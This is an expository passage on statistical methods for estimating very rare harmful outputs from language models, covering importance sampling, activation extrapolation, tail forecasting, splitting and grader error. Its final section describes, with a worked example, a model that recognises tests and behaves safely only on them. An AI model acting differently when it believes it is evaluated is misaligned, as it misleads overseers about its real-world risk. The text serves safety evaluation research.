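Agents fail benchmark tasks often enough that a few hundred runs are informative. Seriously harmful answers should be much rarer, but a popular language model gives so many answers that very rare ones still occur. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100 million uses, a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. A tester who tries a million prompts has a 99% chance of finding no failures. At a billion uses a day, the same model gives about ten harmful answers daily.

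If a model gives no harmful answers to a million test prompts, the zero-failure bound only puts its failure probability below three in a million. At a billion answers a day, that would allow up to 3,000 harmful ones. Most tests are much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of prompts.

Both the prompts that users send and the tokens that the model samples in reply are random. If p(x) is the probability of a harmful answer to prompt x, the failure probability is the average of p(x) over all the prompts in real use. One answer per prompt gives a poor estimate of p(x). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-tuned open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always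 chose the most likely token. When it generated 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests produced at least one answer that the grader classified as harmful.

Researchers have tried several ways to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. All of them need fewer runs because they add assumptions, and those assumptions fail in different ways.

### Extrapolating from inside the model

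Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a problem small enough that estimates could be checked against the true probabilities. They used models with one, two and four layers and always took the most likely next token, so only the input was random. Inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens, drawn from eight distributions such as Python code or Spanish text. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used the model picking one particular token next. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method then had about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

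Researchers have tried two kinds of importance sampling. One adjusts each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's score. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that only have an effect together.

Their alternative, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find an input that causes the failure:

1. Run the model on *n* random inputs and record its activations, the 512 internal numbers from which it calculates its final token scores.
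2. Split each record into its component along one direction that favours the target token, and everything else. Choose the split so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records.
4. Count the share of these in which the target token would win.

Recombining the two parts across 65,000 runs produces over four billion combinations. The estimate is right if the parts are independent, but it can be wrong if they are only uncorrelated. For example, the two coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius 1 are uncorrelated but can never both exceed 0.8. Each exceeds 0.8 about 20% of the time, so recombining them would give this impossible event a probability of about 4%.

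The table shows the typical factor by which each method missed the true probability, calculated from Wu and Hilton's squared errors in logarithms.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, positions adjusted separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

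Importance sampling did best, but Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's results because many of the raw estimates were zero. The adjustment used a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew, which a real tester would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with an error measure that allows zero estimates without adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Extrapolation never returned zero, but it overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

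Parulekar and Liu also applied splitting, the staged method López used for network overloads, to the activations. Its estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation but more scattered. Splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. So a tester has to decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before choosing a method.

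More runs would make importance sampling more accurate, because it is unbiased, but they cannot correct the error extrapolation makes when it wrongly assumes independence. When Wu and Hilton gave extrapolation far more than its normal budget, its accuracy levelled off and was still worse than that of importance sampling. They remain interested in extrapolation because some failures are too hard to find by searching. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

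### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know how dangerous the worst of 100,000 prompts would be after testing only 1,000. They measure p(x) for every test prompt and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, which Mandrioli and Maggio applied to the care service, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

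ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the worst prompt's probability by the same fraction. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance, the exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the fraction is two-thirds. The forecast chance for the worst prompt in 10,000 is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and for the worst in 100,000 it is 1.7%.

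Most of the tests on dangerous information measured the probability of one specific sentence. This can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities, without repeated sampling, but it leaves out other sentences with the same content. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

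These estimates have no confidence level. The theory allows three shapes of tail, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them. Their tests extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires six. They expect the line to extend that far, but checking this would require running a billion prompts.

The tail can also change shape beyond the scores seen in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses an unusual dialect in which the model's safety training does not work, and the model answers every such prompt harmfully. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including one. If it includes none, the ten highest scores show no sign of the problem, however well the line fits them. A billion prompts a day would include 10,000 in that dialect.

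### An altered copy of the model

Importance sampling can also estimate p(x) for a single prompt, by sampling answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. An answer's weight is the product, over all its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the copy's, so small differences accumulate. If the original gives each of 50 tokens a probability 10% higher than the copy does, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

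Angell and colleagues needed only 500 to 1,000 answers per request to match the results from 10,000 ordinary answers. They could estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. But they needed examples of harmful answers to build and tune the copy, and they could not use their reference figures to confirm probabilities much below 10⁻⁴.

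Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the copy without any examples of the failure. The tester supplies a *surrogate*, a smoothly varying signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. Training then goes as follows:

1. Draw 128 texts from the copy, which starts out identical to the original.
2. Adjust the copy's parameters to raise the surrogate, minus a penalty for moving away from the original's token probabilities.
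3. Increase the penalty if the weights have become too uneven, as measured by the effective sample size, and reduce it if they are more even than necessary.
4. After 300 rounds, freeze the copy, draw new texts from it and calculate the weighted share of failures.

They tried this on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which is 20 times larger. Most of the events were again harmless, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in the text. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% would take about 10¹¹ ordinary texts, so they needed a way to get reference values with less computation. At each position in an ordinary text, the model assigns the token a probability of coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate, and every text contributes to it even if the token never appears. This method doesn't work for harmful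 answers in general, because nobody can list all their possible wordings.

For GPT-2 Small, the table shows the number of texts needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column compares total compute, including training.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary texts | Texts from the copy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given token within 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times lower |
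| Three given tokens in order, within 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times lower |
| Three given tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times lower |
| Three very common tokens in any order, within 10 | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | 146 times higher |

The saving is largest for rare, simple events. It shrinks when the event can happen in several ways, which is worrying because a harmful answer can take many forms. For single tokens of similar rarity within ten, Gemma-2 also needed about four times as many texts from the copy as GPT-2 Small did.

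The weighted estimate is unbiased as long as the copy can produce every failing text. But as with simulated traffic, a single campaign can miss a whole kind of failure. If the copy makes only English harmful answers more common, for example, the campaign may miss the French ones. The weights would still look even and the effective sample size would be high, because both are calculated only from answers that the copy produced. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these checks cannot guarantee that a campaign has covered failures nobody has observed.

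### Learning how close an answer is to failure

Splitting needs a measure of how close a case is to failure, and conversations have no obvious one. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn one from examples. They pass model responses through Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model that grades safety, and record its activations. Their best measure was a response's position along the direction in which the activations vary most. Splitting then proceeds as usual, with each level set so that about a tenth of the cases pass.

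The last level is a region A of high scores, which overlaps with the truly harmful responses T but does not match them. Two quantities from labelled examples correct for this. *Precision* is the share of responses in A that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful responses that are in A. The responses that are both harmful and in A have probability P(A) × precision, which is also P(T) × recall, so

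P(T) = P(A) × precision / recall

Precision depends on how common harmful responses are, so testers cannot reuse the correction for a different population. Suppose A contains 75% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of the labelled examples are harmful, precision is 89%. In a population where only one response in 10,000 is harmful, precision is below 1%, and a tester who still used 89% would overestimate the harm rate by a factor of 120. Wang and colleagues found a smaller error when they moved to a different set of adversarial conversations, about 42% with the old correction and 2.9% with a new one.

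SCARCE comes with a guarantee that holds at every level of the splitting. Let M be the ratio of the running estimate to the true value. M starts at 1 and, if no level's estimate is too high on average, M does not rise on average either. A quantity like this that can never be negative satisfies Ville's inequality:

probability that M ever reaches 1/δ ≤ δ

With 95% confidence, the estimate is therefore less than 20 times too high. A regulator mainly needs protection against estimates that are too low, but the inequality sets no limit on how low they can be, and an estimate of zero would always satisfy it.

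The reported average error for language models is 2.6%, but the reference figures used to measure it were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the true error could be several times larger. Harmful outputs were also rare in these references only because Wang and colleagues assumed that few users are adversarial. The grader classified between 5% and 25% of responses to adversarial users as harmful, and they multiplied this rate by η, an assumed share of adversarial users between 0.1% and 10%. This does not test whether SCARCE can find a kind of harm that is rare even in responses to adversarial users. The result is also proportional to η, which cannot be determined by sampling from the model.

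### When the grader errs more often than the model

All these methods estimate how often the grader reports harm. Let *p* be the true harm rate, *s* the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

flagged share = s · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose one answer in 100 million is harmful, and a detector flags 90% of harmful answers and one in 10,000 harmless ones. A billion answers would then produce about nine correct alarms and 100,000 false ones, so the share of answers flagged would be about 10,000 times the harm rate. Subtracting the false alarm rate would correct this only if the tester knew that rate to within about one in 100 million. Measuring it that precisely would take about a trillion harmless answers, which would produce about 100 million false alarms.

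A grader with this false-alarm rate would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests that Angell and colleagues repeated 10,000 times, even if the model were perfectly safe. Their grader was probably better than that. It flagged answers from another model, Olmo-3-7B, for only 17.9% of requests, which implies a false-alarm rate of at most about two in 100,000 on that model's answers. If the rate was similar for Llama-3.1-8B, false alarms explain only a small part of the 74% of requests flagged for that model. But a false-alarm rate of two in 100,000 is still 2,000 times a harm rate of 10⁻⁸.

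People can recheck the flagged answers, which importance sampling makes practical because the whole estimate may depend on a few hundred answers. Rechecking removes false alarms but does not find the harmful answers that the grader missed. In the example above, the missed answers are one in a billion of all answers, so finding them is a harder version of the original problem.

### Test prompts and real users

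The estimates also depend on how the prompts are worded. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is poor evidence about another.

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, but note that adversarial users may adapt to the model and that ordinary users find new uses for it.

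A harder problem arises if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Let *r* be the share of test prompts that it recognises, *a* its failure probability on those, and *b* its failure probability on the rest. Then

failure probability in the test = r · a + (1 − r) · b

Suppose a model recognises 99% of test prompts as tests and never fails on those, but fails on one in a million of the rest. The tester measures a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. In real use, where there are no tests to recognise, the probability is 10⁻⁶, so a billion uses a day produce about 1,000 harmful answers instead of the ten implied by the test result.

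More runs cannot correct this. A billion test prompts would yield about ten failures and a relative standard error of 32%. With 100 billion, the standard error would fall to about 3%, but the estimate would still converge to 10⁻⁸. Importance sampling and splitting converge to the same wrong figure faster, because both estimate the probability under test conditions. Forecasts from the riskiest prompts use scores that are already too low.

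A tester who knew *r* could correct the estimate by dividing it by 1 − *r*. But *r* has to be known very precisely, because the corrected estimate would be ten times higher if *r* were 99.9% instead of 99%. Some evidence about *r* comes from the reasoning that many models write before answering. OpenAI searches this reasoning for "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks may underestimate *r*.

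Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company advises readers to consider its test results together with its findings on how aware the model is of being evaluated, and with the limits of its monitoring.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every input the model could meet in real use at least a tiny probability. Some of those inputs would not look like a test, and a good enough estimation method would register the failures they cause. Failure would have to be defined very strictly, because strange inputs can also produce bad answers by accident. The result would show whether the model can fail catastrophically, but not how often it would do so in real use, because the test distribution differs from the operating distribution.

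Monitoring real use avoids artificial prompts and tests that the model can recognise. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the riskiest prompts as they arrive and forecasting how much longer the model can run at low risk. However, the grader still makes errors, and the public is already using the model while it is being monitored.
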